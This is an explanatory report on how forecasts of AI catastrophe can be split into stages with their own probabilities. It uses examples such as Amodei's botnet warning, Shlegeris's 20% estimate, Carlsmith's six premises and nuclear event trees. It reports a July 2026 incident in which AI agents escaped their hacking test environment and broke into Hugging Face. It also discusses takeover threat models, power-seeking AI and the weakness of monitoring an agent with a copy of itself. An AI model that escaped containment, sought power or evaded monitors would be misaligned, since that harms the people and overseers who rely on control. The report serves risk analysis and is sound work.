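# Splitting forecasts of AI catastrophe into stages that can be checked

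## Why a forecast of AI catastrophe contains several claims

A forecast of AI catastrophe is a prediction that artificial intelligence will, or may, cause harm on a very large scale by some date. Researchers and company executives have made such forecasts for years, and in the autumn of 2026 several of them gave time frames of a year or less. Most of these forecasts combine three claims: an AI system does something outside its authorised limits (the trigger), the effects spread before anyone contains them (propagation), and people suffer harm of some stated size (the societal outcome). Each step can happen without the next. If the forecaster gives a single number for the whole chain, or no number at all, nobody can tell afterwards which part was right.

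Forecasters can address this by separating the claims, giving each a probability, and writing down in advance what would count as it coming true. Risk analysts have long used a step-by-step method to estimate the chance that a reactor or dam will fail. Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to answer questions with fixed closing dates, offer a model for writing the questions precisely. Two warnings from 2026 show why forecasts about AI need both separate steps and precise questions.

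### Amodei's warning about the internet

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had run out of control in July (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). An agent is an AI program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*).

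The July swarm did little damage. Amodei's worry was about a stronger swarm with a similar degree of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intended. In 6–12 months, he wrote, agents of that kind "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" by means of a "persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Counted from the essay's publication on 12 September, the window runs from March to September 2027. The passage holds at least five claims:

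1. AI capabilities go on improving at an accelerating rate.
2. At some point in the window, a swarm of agents has the technical ability to seize the internet and hold it.
3. That swarm is about as misaligned as the one in July.
4. A takeover could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
5. The possible damage grows from there if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

The sentence does not make a sixth claim, that some swarm will actually do it, and it gives no probability. News readers could easily have thought otherwise. According to the summary line of *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei warned that swarms "could take over the internet as soon as six months from now". That wording keeps only the earliest date in the window and sounds more like a forecast of an event than a statement about an ability. The difference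 matters for checking because an ability may never be used, as when the United States and the Soviet Union were able to destroy each other's cities for decades and neither did.

Some of the five claims could be true while others are false. A capable swarm might exist in a laboratory and never escape. Misaligned agents might escape repeatedly but be too weak to hold more than a few thousand machines. Security experts doubted the second claim from the start. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported their view that a botnet on that scale might not be feasible. A takeover might also succeed but do far less damage than Amodei feared if network operators cleaned up within days.

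Amodei was trying to make the first claim false. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI risk is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and reasonably argues that the choices of developers and governments change the size of the risk. This means that an uneventful 2027 cannot count against the warning unless someone writes down beforehand how much slowing down would be enough to prevent the danger.

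### Shlegeris's estimate of 20%

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote on X in November 2026 that he saw a serious chance, "maybe 20%", of a situation in the next twelve months in which "AI misalignment issues prevent you from going about life normally". Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, and the blogger Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, both give this wording. Shlegeris said this could happen because the reader is dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage, for instance because someone has released bioweapons or major wars have started.

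The 20% covers several alternatives joined by "or", and the sentence does not divide it among them. One person might put nearly all of the 20% on war and almost nothing on enslavement, while another might do the reverse. Both could agree with the sentence, though they expect very different years and would want different precautions. The sentence also contains a claim about cause. If a major war broke out in 2027 for reasons unconnected with AI, the reader's normal life might well stop, but the forecast would still have been wrong. AI agents could also misbehave seriously all year without disrupting normal life.

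If nothing happens by November 2027, Shlegeris could correctly say that he had given that outcome an 80% chance. The outcome would still count slightly against him when compared with a rival who had put the danger at 1%. The rival would have given it a 99% chance, so the evidence would favour the rival by about 1.24 to 1, which is very weak evidence on a very large disagreement. Observers would learn more from earlier steps on which the two also disagreed, but the sentence gives no odds for any such steps.

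The table lists four invented situations in the autumn of 2027 and invented replies that each man could make.

| Situation | Amodei could say | Shlegeris could say |
|---|---|---|
| No serious incident | The ability existed, or the slowdown worked | This was the 80% case |
| Agents escape from a laboratory and engineers stop them within days | The behaviour he described came back | Misalignment was a real problem, though daily life went on |
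| Agents hold several million computers for a month, at a cost of $5 billion | A swarm did what he feared, on a smaller scale | Life was not normal for the people who lost services or work |
| Two states go to war over AI, with no rogue system involved | His essay concerned a different danger | The war was collateral damage |

In every row, the author can choose after the event which of the claims was the important one. None of the replies would be dishonest, and some are concessions that a fair-minded author might make.

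### Scenario, prediction and probability

Part of the confusion comes from treating a scenario, a most likely year and a median date as the same thing. A scenario is a connected account of how events might unfold, and it need not carry any probability. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive, with one ending in which developers race and another in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it both their best guess and one of many possible futures. They later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across the board), while their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster can therefore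 name 2027 as the most likely year and still think the event probably won't happen that year.

A prediction is a claim that something will happen, so events can contradict it. Scenarios often contain predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. This result is evidence about how fast AI was improving, but it doesn't establish whether either of the scenario's endings is likely.

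A prediction of this kind needs a date. Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris buried the threat among dry qualifiers, and prefers the clarity of the protest group Stop AI's posters, which say "AI WILL KILL US ALL". The posters are clearer in a way, but they give no date, so no number of years without a catastrophe could prove them wrong. Shlegeris's sentence is partly checkable only because of its qualifiers.

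A probability expresses how strongly a forecaster expects an event, on a scale from 0 to 1. One outcome cannot show that a forecast of 20% was mistaken, but over many such forecasts the events should happen about one time in five. Some scoring rules also reward forecasters for stating honest probabilities.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. For events A and B,

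P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

In words: of all the probability the forecaster gives to A, what share also has B in it? Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, used one in a lecture in November 2026. If AI companies built as fast as they could, he said in remarks that Dellinger reports, the world would face "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" within three years. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of human control at 15% over three years, with no such assumption. The two figures can stand together. If they describe the same event, and if he held both at once, he must think an all-out race at most 30% likely, because 30% times one half already uses up the whole 15%. (He had probably raised the 15% by November. His one-year figure went from 4% in September to about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board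 member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.)

Christiano gave another conditional forecast in the same month, about capability. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises it as a 1 in 3 chance, if there is no slowdown, that within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano therefore gave the coin flip, the 1 in 3 and the 10% in answer to three different questions, and the press sometimes confused them. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, applied the coin flip to "the next year or so" and, apparently by mistake, attributed Shlegeris's 20% sentence to Christiano.

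A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition holds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the report that prompted Shlegeris's post, came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The report forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If there is such a slowdown, nobody will be able to score the forecast as right or wrong.

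A forecast can be scored only if its question resolves, which means that an adjudicator (a person, panel or organisation) applies rules written in advance and declares the answer. "Will it rain in Geneva on 1 March?" is easy to resolve once the rules name a weather station and a minimum amount of rain. Most statements about AI catastrophe are too vague for an adjudicator to resolve without guessing.

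### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts test whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but not what the questioner had in mind. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what any part of the question means before answering it, the question needs more work.

Amodei's warning can be put to the clairvoyant as a question: will a swarm of AI agents be capable of taking over the entire internet by 12 September 2027? The date is clear, but "entire internet" has to be replaced with a share of connected devices, since no botnet will hold all of them. "Persistent" has to be defined as a number of days. The clairvoyant would also need to know whether an unreleased swarm inside a company counts, and which safeguards are switched on.

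"Capable" is the hardest word to check, because even someone who knew everything that will happen would know only what each swarm does, not what an idle swarm could have done. One solution is to ask about an event, such as whether AI agents acting without human direction control a given number of machines for a given number of days. This is easy to check, but Amodei did not make that claim. The other is to ask about a test, such as whether a named evaluator reports that agents took over a given share of a simulated network. This is closer to what he wrote, but people would then argue about how well the simulation resembles the real internet.

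Shlegeris's sentence is clearer about time and gives a number, although "maybe 20%" is approximate. The clairvoyant would first need to know who "you" is, since a war in one region might end normal life for millions of his readers and barely affect the others. The sentence also doesn't specify how abnormal life must be, or for how long. Lockdowns kept billions of people from going about life normally in the spring of 2020, and it is unclear whether a disruption of that size would count. The range of causes is unclear too. If a terrorist used an obedient AI model to design a pathogen, most researchers would call it misuse rather than misalignment, but "collateral damage related to all this" might include it. Even "dead", the plainest word in the sentence, poses a practical problem, because nobody would be left to resolve the forecast if everyone died.

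Some of this vagueness lies in the events themselves. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things people may mean when they say how much time is left, including the development of a system with particular capabilities, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter in practice, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. He expects the loss of control to be gradual, so even someone who could see the whole process might not be able to say which day it happened. The forecaster has to choose a marker, and has good reason to do so before the outcome is known, because another marker would usually be just as defensible.

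Forecasters in this field know the problem well, and Shlegeris's own organisation, Redwood Research, has pressed others on it. Its post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined Anthropic's term "powerful AI" precisely enough for events to prove the prediction true or false. It put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, an estimate that predates the faster progress of 2026. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had also made intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

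The same request applies to every warning of this kind. Judging by these two cases, for a stranger to be able to check a later claim of foresight, the forecaster must write down beforehand at least each claim separately, a probability for each, the assumptions behind it, a date, a threshold, and the name of whoever will decide whether it came true. The forecaster should probably also record what people who disagreed expected at the time, because predicting an event that everyone expected earns little credit.

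## What counts as trigger, propagation and societal outcome

A forecaster who writes down each claim separately has to decide where one ends and the next begins. The boundaries used here are conventions, and other writers on catastrophic risk have drawn them differently.

The trigger is the first event in a scenario that departs from normal operation, such as an agent connecting to the public internet when it is authorised to use only a test network. The trigger starts with that act, even if the act does no damage. "Normal" has to mean what the operator had authorised before the event, since an operator could otherwise excuse almost any behaviour afterwards. The trigger ends when someone stops the act where it began or when its effects spread further.

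Propagation is the spread of those effects to other systems, organisations or places, or their escalation, before anyone contains them. To make clear what counts as "other", the forecaster should name a boundary around the place of origin. The organisation that was running the AI system is a sensible default. Propagation starts when the effects cross that boundary or, for scenarios about escalation in a single place, when they pass a level of severity that the forecaster wrote down beforehand. It ends when the effects have neither spread nor worsened for a stated time, perhaps fourteen days. The waiting period is needed because engineers can rarely be sure immediately that they have found every copy of a program.

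The societal outcome is the resulting harm to people, property or institutions once it reaches a measurable threshold, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage within 90 days of the trigger. Smaller harms count towards the total, but the outcome starts only when the total reaches the threshold. It ends on the date when counting stops.

The stages can overlap in time. If agents disabled a hospital's records on the first day, patients might die while the agents were still spreading through other networks, so the societal outcome would begin before propagation had ended. The stages are still ordered, because each needs the one before it to have begun.

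### Event trees and fault trees

The practice of following an accident step by step comes largely from nuclear safety. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses both methods.

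An event tree begins with an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core. For each safety system in turn, the analyst draws one branch for success and another for failure. The branching continues until each sequence ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the core, according to the definition in the NRC's *Event tree* (2021).

An analyst could draw a similar tree for an AI agent. Suppose the initiating event is that the agent leaves its test environment. The tree then has three branching points:

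1. Does the developer stop the agent before it reaches another organisation? If so, the path ends with a trigger and nothing more.
2. If not, do outside defenders contain it before it controls 100,000 computers? If so, the path ends with limited propagation.
3. If not, do hospitals, banks and power companies keep essential services running on their backups? If so, the path ends with wide propagation and harm below the threshold. If not, it ends with the societal outcome.

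Three yes-or-no questions could in principle give eight endings, but this tree has only four, because a success at any point closes the path.

A fault tree works backwards from one failure in the event tree, which the NRC's *Top event* (2021) describes as the fault tree's starting point. The analyst looks for every combination of smaller failures that could produce it. The hospitals' backups might fail because the agent reached them over the same network as the main system, or because the backups were out of date and the staff had no paper procedures. Either of the causes joined by "or" is enough, while those joined by "and" must occur together. Nuclear analysts pay particular attention to any single problem that could disable several components at once. An AI developer who monitors an agent with a second copy of the same model has such a problem, because one flaw might affect both.

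The nuclear industry also divides its assessments into three levels, described in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). Level 1 estimates how often a reactor core could be damaged, Level 2 how much radioactive material would reach the environment and how quickly, and Level 3 the health effects and economic losses. Each level depends on the one before. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016), an earlier NRC backgrounder, states that a Level 2 analysis "assumes core damage".

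The levels roughly match trigger, propagation and outcome, though Level 1 extends well past the trigger. Course slides from the Idaho National Laboratory define a hazard partly as "a deviation from normal conditions". By that definition the broken pipe is already the trigger, although most broken pipes never lead to core damage.

For reactors, uncertainty grows from level to level. Engineers understand the protective systems in Level 1 very well, while Level 3 depends on such things as wind direction. But Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance, which suits AI systems poorly because they work in open-ended settings and their decisions are hard to inspect. An AI forecast may therefore be very uncertain at the trigger as well as at the outcome.

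### Where other schemes make the cuts

The closest relative of the three stages comes from the study of human extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask how a disaster starts, how it reaches a global scale, and how it reaches everyone. They call these phases origin, scaling and endgame. A layer of defence belongs to each: prevention stops catastrophes from occurring, response keeps them from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive a global one. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

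p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has occurred, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

The first and last stages of the extinction scheme come later than the ones used here. An agent that escapes from a laboratory and harms nobody is a trigger, but it adds nothing to c, which requires an actual catastrophe. A global catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would pass almost any threshold for a societal outcome, but in the extinction scheme it only begins the endgame. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divided the stages according to where people could intervene, because they wanted to advise on where to spend money. They acknowledge that the boundaries between the layers "aren't crisp".

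Their account of scaling helps forecasters tell when propagation will be visible. Some disasters, such as a large asteroid strike, are global from the start. Others grow by "leverage", meaning a very large increase in a few steps, or "cascade" through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. One of their examples is an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They class its scaling as either leverage or a rapid cascade. The difference matters greatly for checking a forecast, because a cascade leaves time to observe propagation and score it, whereas under leverage there may be almost nothing to observe between the trigger and the outcome.

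Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, also use three parts, which are the critical systems affected, the mechanisms of global spread, and the failures of prevention and mitigation. These are dimensions for sorting scenarios and don't form a sequence. In their asteroid example, people lack the technology to deflect the object (a failure of mitigation), dust spreads round the world (the mechanism), and the loss of sunlight undermines the food supply (the critical system). The failure is last in their list but happens first, and further failures could occur at any later point, for instance if governments had stored no food. Like the other schemes, theirs treats spread separately, since a regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe.

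A scheme designed for AI puts its first cut earlier. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give this simplified product:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

The first factor describes a situation where nothing has gone wrong yet. Amodei's warning about the internet was largely a claim of this kind, so it fits none of the three stages. A forecaster who wants credit for predicting a capability needs a separate question about it, placed before the trigger. The product also has no factor for propagation, so only its last term distinguishes a misused model that harms one company from one that harms a whole country. The fuller method of Wisakanto and colleagues covers propagation by tracing a path from a feature of the AI system, through intermediate steps, to the part of society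 that is harmed, and by describing how the risk changes or grows between steps.

| Scheme | Closest to the trigger | Closest to propagation | Closest to the societal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC levels | Level 1: initiating event to core damage | Level 2: release of radioactive material | Level 3: health effects and economic losses |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Origin, up to a first catastrophe | Scaling to a global catastrophe | Endgame: extinction |
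| Avin and colleagues | Failures of prevention | Mechanisms of global spread | Critical systems pushed past their limits |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, simple product | Misuse of an existing capability | No separate factor | Harm, given misuse |

All four separate the start of a disaster from its final harm, and all but Avin's also make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier steps. They disagree mainly about how much has to go wrong before the first stage is complete. Placing the trigger early, before any damage, is useful for AI forecasts because harmless departures from authorised limits are likely to be much more common than catastrophes, so observers can learn from them sooner.

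### Four hard cases

The definitions work best for a sudden accident with one cause. Four other kinds of case put them under strain.

The most difficult case is a slow loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could displace people from the economy, culture and government without an abrupt event or a coordinated power grab. Companies would replace workers because their competitors did, and states funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. This could happen without any AI system exceeding its authorised limits, because people would have authorised every step.

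A forecaster can replace the missing event with a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century. The trigger might then be two consecutive years with labour's share below 50%, and propagation might be a similar fall in a stated number of other countries. Labour's share may also fall for reasons unconnected with AI, so this trigger is only a convenient marker. The outcome is harder to specify. In what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, which statisticians can measure. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through state payments or the shares they own, but lose their say over what the economy does, and there is no agreed measure of that loss.

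*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses "triggering event" differently from how this report uses "trigger". It describes an "accumulative" path on which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a "triggering event" causes an irreversible collapse. In this report, that event is the final step of propagation, and the trigger is whichever early disruption the forecaster has named as the start.

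Suppose a criminal steals a model and uses it to attack a water company. The model does what its new user asks, so it is odd to describe it as out of control, but the theft is still the trigger because it is the first departure from normal operation. The theft also takes the model outside the developer's organisation, and if that were the boundary, every theft would count as propagation. The forecaster should therefore draw the boundary around both the developer and the thief. Propagation then begins when the thief uses the model against someone else or passes on a copy.

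As with Shlegeris's forecast, the cause has to match the prediction as well as the harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate malicious origins from accidents and from harms that nobody foresaw. A forecaster who expected misaligned AI to attack the water supply should get no credit for the criminal's attack.

An event that engineers contain within hours is easier to classify. The trigger happened, but the societal outcome did not, unless the harm was very quick. Whether propagation happened depends on how far the effects spread. The agents of July 2026, for example, had already broken into another company. If reaching a single outside computer is enough, almost every escape will count as propagation, so the forecaster should set a minimum extent, such as ten organisations. Extent is a better measure than duration because an attack can spread widely within a few hours. Avin and colleagues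 observe that a cyberattack can cascade through critical systems at the speed of digital communication.

Contained events are informative, and nuclear regulators use them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its risk models to judge how serious a near miss was and marks its inspection findings green, white, yellow or red. The group says that only one of these near misses and equipment problems in four decades led to core damage. A forecaster who says that an AI incident "nearly" became a disaster should likewise be able to identify the branch of the tree where it stopped and the defences that remained.

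The last case is harm caused mainly by the human response. For example, a few agents might escape and do very little, but a frightened government might order the large cloud companies to switch off their data centres for a week, at a cost of $20 billion. Avin and colleagues similarly note that shock effects such as social unrest could do more harm than the original disturbance.

There is a good argument for counting the $20 billion. The shutdown would not have happened without the escape, and the losses are just as real to the people who bear them. But someone who predicted that agents would wreck the economy was wrong about how it would happen, and their warnings may have contributed to the panic. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a related point using bank runs, in which depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing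 their money. It is probably fairest to set two thresholds in advance, one for all harm that follows the trigger and one for harm done by the AI system's own actions, so that a forecaster can be right about the first and wrong about the second.

If the agents never escaped and the government acted on a rumour, the trigger did not happen and the forecast fails at the first stage, however much the shutdown cost. Jedlička thinks that disruption caused by the expectation of advanced AI could be among the most consequential kinds. Anyone who agrees should write a separate scenario with a social trigger, such as an emergency order to disconnect data centres, rather than count the panic as a success for a forecast about rogue agents.

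### How many stages to use

Using three stages is convenient but not necessary. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has six premises. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research group SaferAI maps each pathway from hazard to harm in as many steps as it needs. Wisakanto and colleagues also vary the number of steps, using fewer for a direct technical failure than for a slow change in society.

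More stages help locate an error. Suppose a forecaster expects escaped agents to seize a million computers, and they seize only a thousand. With a single propagation stage, observers would learn only that the spread was smaller than predicted. With separate stages for breaking into machines, copying to new ones and surviving removal, they might find that the agents broke in easily and copied themselves well but lost each machine within a day. This would show that the forecaster had judged the agents' attacking skill correctly but underestimated the defenders.

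Each new stage also needs its own threshold, date and source of evidence, and requires the adjudicator to make another decision that could be disputed. If every stage carried an independent 5% chance of a serious dispute, a forecast with three stages would have about a 14% chance of at least one, and a forecast with ten stages about 40%. The 5% is invented, and is surely too low for a step as vague as "the agents had a long-term plan". If each question also assumes that the previous step happened, all the later questions become void when an early step doesn't happen, and the work of writing their criteria is wasted.

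It makes sense to start with three stages and split one only where people disagree about what happens inside it and someone could observe the answer. Much of the dispute over Amodei's botnet was about scale, so in that case it would help to divide propagation into reaching the machines and keeping control of them. If two forecasters disagree only about whether agents will escape, adding stages after the escape won't help them much. Keeping the smaller steps inside the original three stages lets readers compare a detailed forecast with a simple one.

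Two stages, trigger and outcome, are enough for a scenario in which an AI system goes from a laboratory to worldwide effects in one step. The forecaster may as well drop the propagation question, because it would have the same answer as the outcome question.

### Risks with no clear sequence

Some critics would object to dividing a forecast into stages at all. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) doubt that event trees and fault trees on their own can give deep insight into catastrophic AI risk, because it arises from interacting technical, economic, political and social factors. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies use their economic power to shape laws and opinion, which brings them more economic power. Such a loop has no natural beginning. If only risks with a clear first event can be forecast in stages, forecasters may focus on those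 risks and neglect the slow ones, which could be just as dangerous.

A forecast can be divided into stages even if the events it predicts don't happen in stages. Someone who predicts a diffuse catastrophe must still expect some observable changes in five or ten years. They can write those down as thresholds with dates, without claiming that any of them comes first or causes the next. Kasirzadeh herself expects societies to cross critical thresholds on the way to collapse, though she leaves setting their values to other work. If a forecaster can't name a single threshold, the forecast can't be checked, with or without stages.

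Jedlička's criticism of the gradual scenarios gives this reply some support. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out how people would resist. If he is right, a slow loss of influence would provoke organised opposition, perhaps strikes, bans and new laws, whose dates an adjudicator can look up. But he also expects such conflicts to send events down different paths or reverse them, so a forecaster should score each threshold separately and not assume a fixed order.

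A series of thresholds can show that society changed in the predicted direction, but in a system full of feedback loops it can't show that AI drove the change. Some of the danger may also be too vague to define a threshold for. A forecaster who thinks a third of the total risk is of this kind should say so and give a separate numerical estimate for it, outside the staged forecast.

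## How the probabilities of the stages combine

Once forecasters have settled the stages of a scenario, they can calculate its probability from the probabilities of the stages. The arithmetic is short and undisputed, but careful people who apply it to AI reach overall probabilities from well under 1% to more than 75%. Some of them attribute part of the difference to the format of the other side's forecasts.

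### The chain rule

Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Write T for the trigger, S for propagation (the spread) and O for the societal outcome. Treating "T and S" as one event and applying the rule twice gives

P(T and S and O) = P(T and S) × P(O given T and S)

= P(T) × P(S given T) × P(O given T and S).

This is the chain rule for three stages. The left side is the joint forecast, and every factor after P(T) is a conditional forecast.

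Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 ways the next year could go. AI agents escape from a laboratory in 400 of them. In 100 of those 400 the agents spread to at least ten organisations, and in 20 of those 100 the damage passes $1 billion. The three factors are 40%, 25% and 20%, and their product is 2%, or 20 futures in 1,000.

The usual mistake is to multiply unconditional probabilities. This forecaster's unconditional probability that escaped agents will do $1 billion of damage next year is 2%, which already includes the chances of escape and spread. The unconditional probability of spread is 10%, which already includes the chance of escape. Multiplying 40%, 10% and 2% gives 0.08%, one twenty-fifth of the correct figure, because it counts the escape three times and the spread twice.

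The mistake is harder to spot when a step could also happen on its own. Hospital backups might fail in 10% of ordinary cyberattacks. But if agents have got past their developer and the outside defenders, they are probably unusually capable, or the defences unusually weak, so 50% might be a better figure. An escape could instead frighten governments into disconnecting vulnerable systems, in which case multiplying the unconditional figures would overestimate the combined probability. Without some idea of how the events depend on each other, we can infer very little about their combined probability from the separate ones. If three events each have a 50% chance, the probability that all three happen could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

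### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known calculation of this kind for AI. He estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems that seek it in ways nobody intended. The argument concerns "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help those plans. Its last premise refers to an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. He estimated each premise's probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

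In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked a group of its "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability of each of the same premises. The table shows their median answers next to Carlsmith's original numbers, with the running product for each.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
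| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
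| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith reported his total as about 5% and asked readers to treat it as tentative. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the updated report doesn't give new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed. Raising the fifth premise from 40% to 78% would have been enough to reach 10%, and so would many combinations of smaller changes.

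The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and their estimate of the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster was close to his, at 10% against 14%. Nearly all the disagreement is about what would happen after such a disaster. Carlsmith's final probability is about 25 times theirs. The fifth premise contributes most to the gap, with a factor of 8, while the fourth contributes a factor of 2.6 and the sixth 2.4. The superforecasters' higher probabilities for the first three premises together halve the gap. Replacing only their 5% for the fifth premise with Carlsmith's 40% would raise their total from 0.2% to 1.7%.

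Unlike the other premises, the sixth depends partly on whether a future run by AI would be bad, and an adjudicator couldn't settle that by looking up what happened. If both sides drop the sixth premise, the gap shrinks to about tenfold.

The 0.2% figure is the product of the superforecasters' median answers on the six premises. When Good Judgment asked them for the chance that all six were true, their answer was 1%, five times as high. Part of the difference may arise because the median answers on different premises usually come from different people, so their product may be a number that no one in the group believed.

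All these estimates predate the AI agents of 2026. A reader who thinks the first two premises are now true can set both to 100%, which raises Carlsmith's total to about 10% and the superforecasters' to 0.3%. The probabilities of the later premises should probably change as well, because there is less time to make AI safe if it arrives in the 2020s than if it arrives in the 2050s.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

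Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, thinks people shouldn't reason this way at all, and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances of winning the nomination at 2%.

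Trump won the nomination. According to Morris (2016), Silver's estimate had risen only to 12 or 13% by early January, and Silver later published a long postmortem of the failure. When Yudkowsky wrote his criticism, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

Yudkowsky finds three errors in arguments of this type:

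1. People multiply probabilities without properly assuming that the earlier stages have happened.
2. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so some of the steps on their list aren't necessary.
3. They avoid numbers close to 0 or 100%, so each extra stage pulls the total down.

He mainly blames the first for Silver's mistake. An example with invented numbers shows how large its effect can be. Suppose an observer in August 2015 saw a 10% chance that Trump was a very strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing any given stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 45% chance. Each stage taken alone then has a chance of just under 50%, as in Silver's list. But the chance of passing all six is about 6%, roughly four times the result of multiplying six 50% chances, because the same unknown, Trump's strength as a candidate, affects every stage. After he has passed four, the observer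 should think it 64% likely that he is a strong candidate and give him a 59% chance of passing the last two.

Yudkowsky adds that this kind of updating is hard to do in imagination. People who suppose that Trump has won four times change their minds less than people who have watched him do it. Forecasters who estimate the later stages of an AI disaster have the same difficulty, since they have to imagine that several things they didn't expect have already happened.

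The third error comes from trying to look reasonably uncertain about every stage. Nate Soares points out in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that someone who does this for n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares, who also works at MIRI, worried that it was mostly a product of the format. Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-premise version of his argument, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. But he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference.

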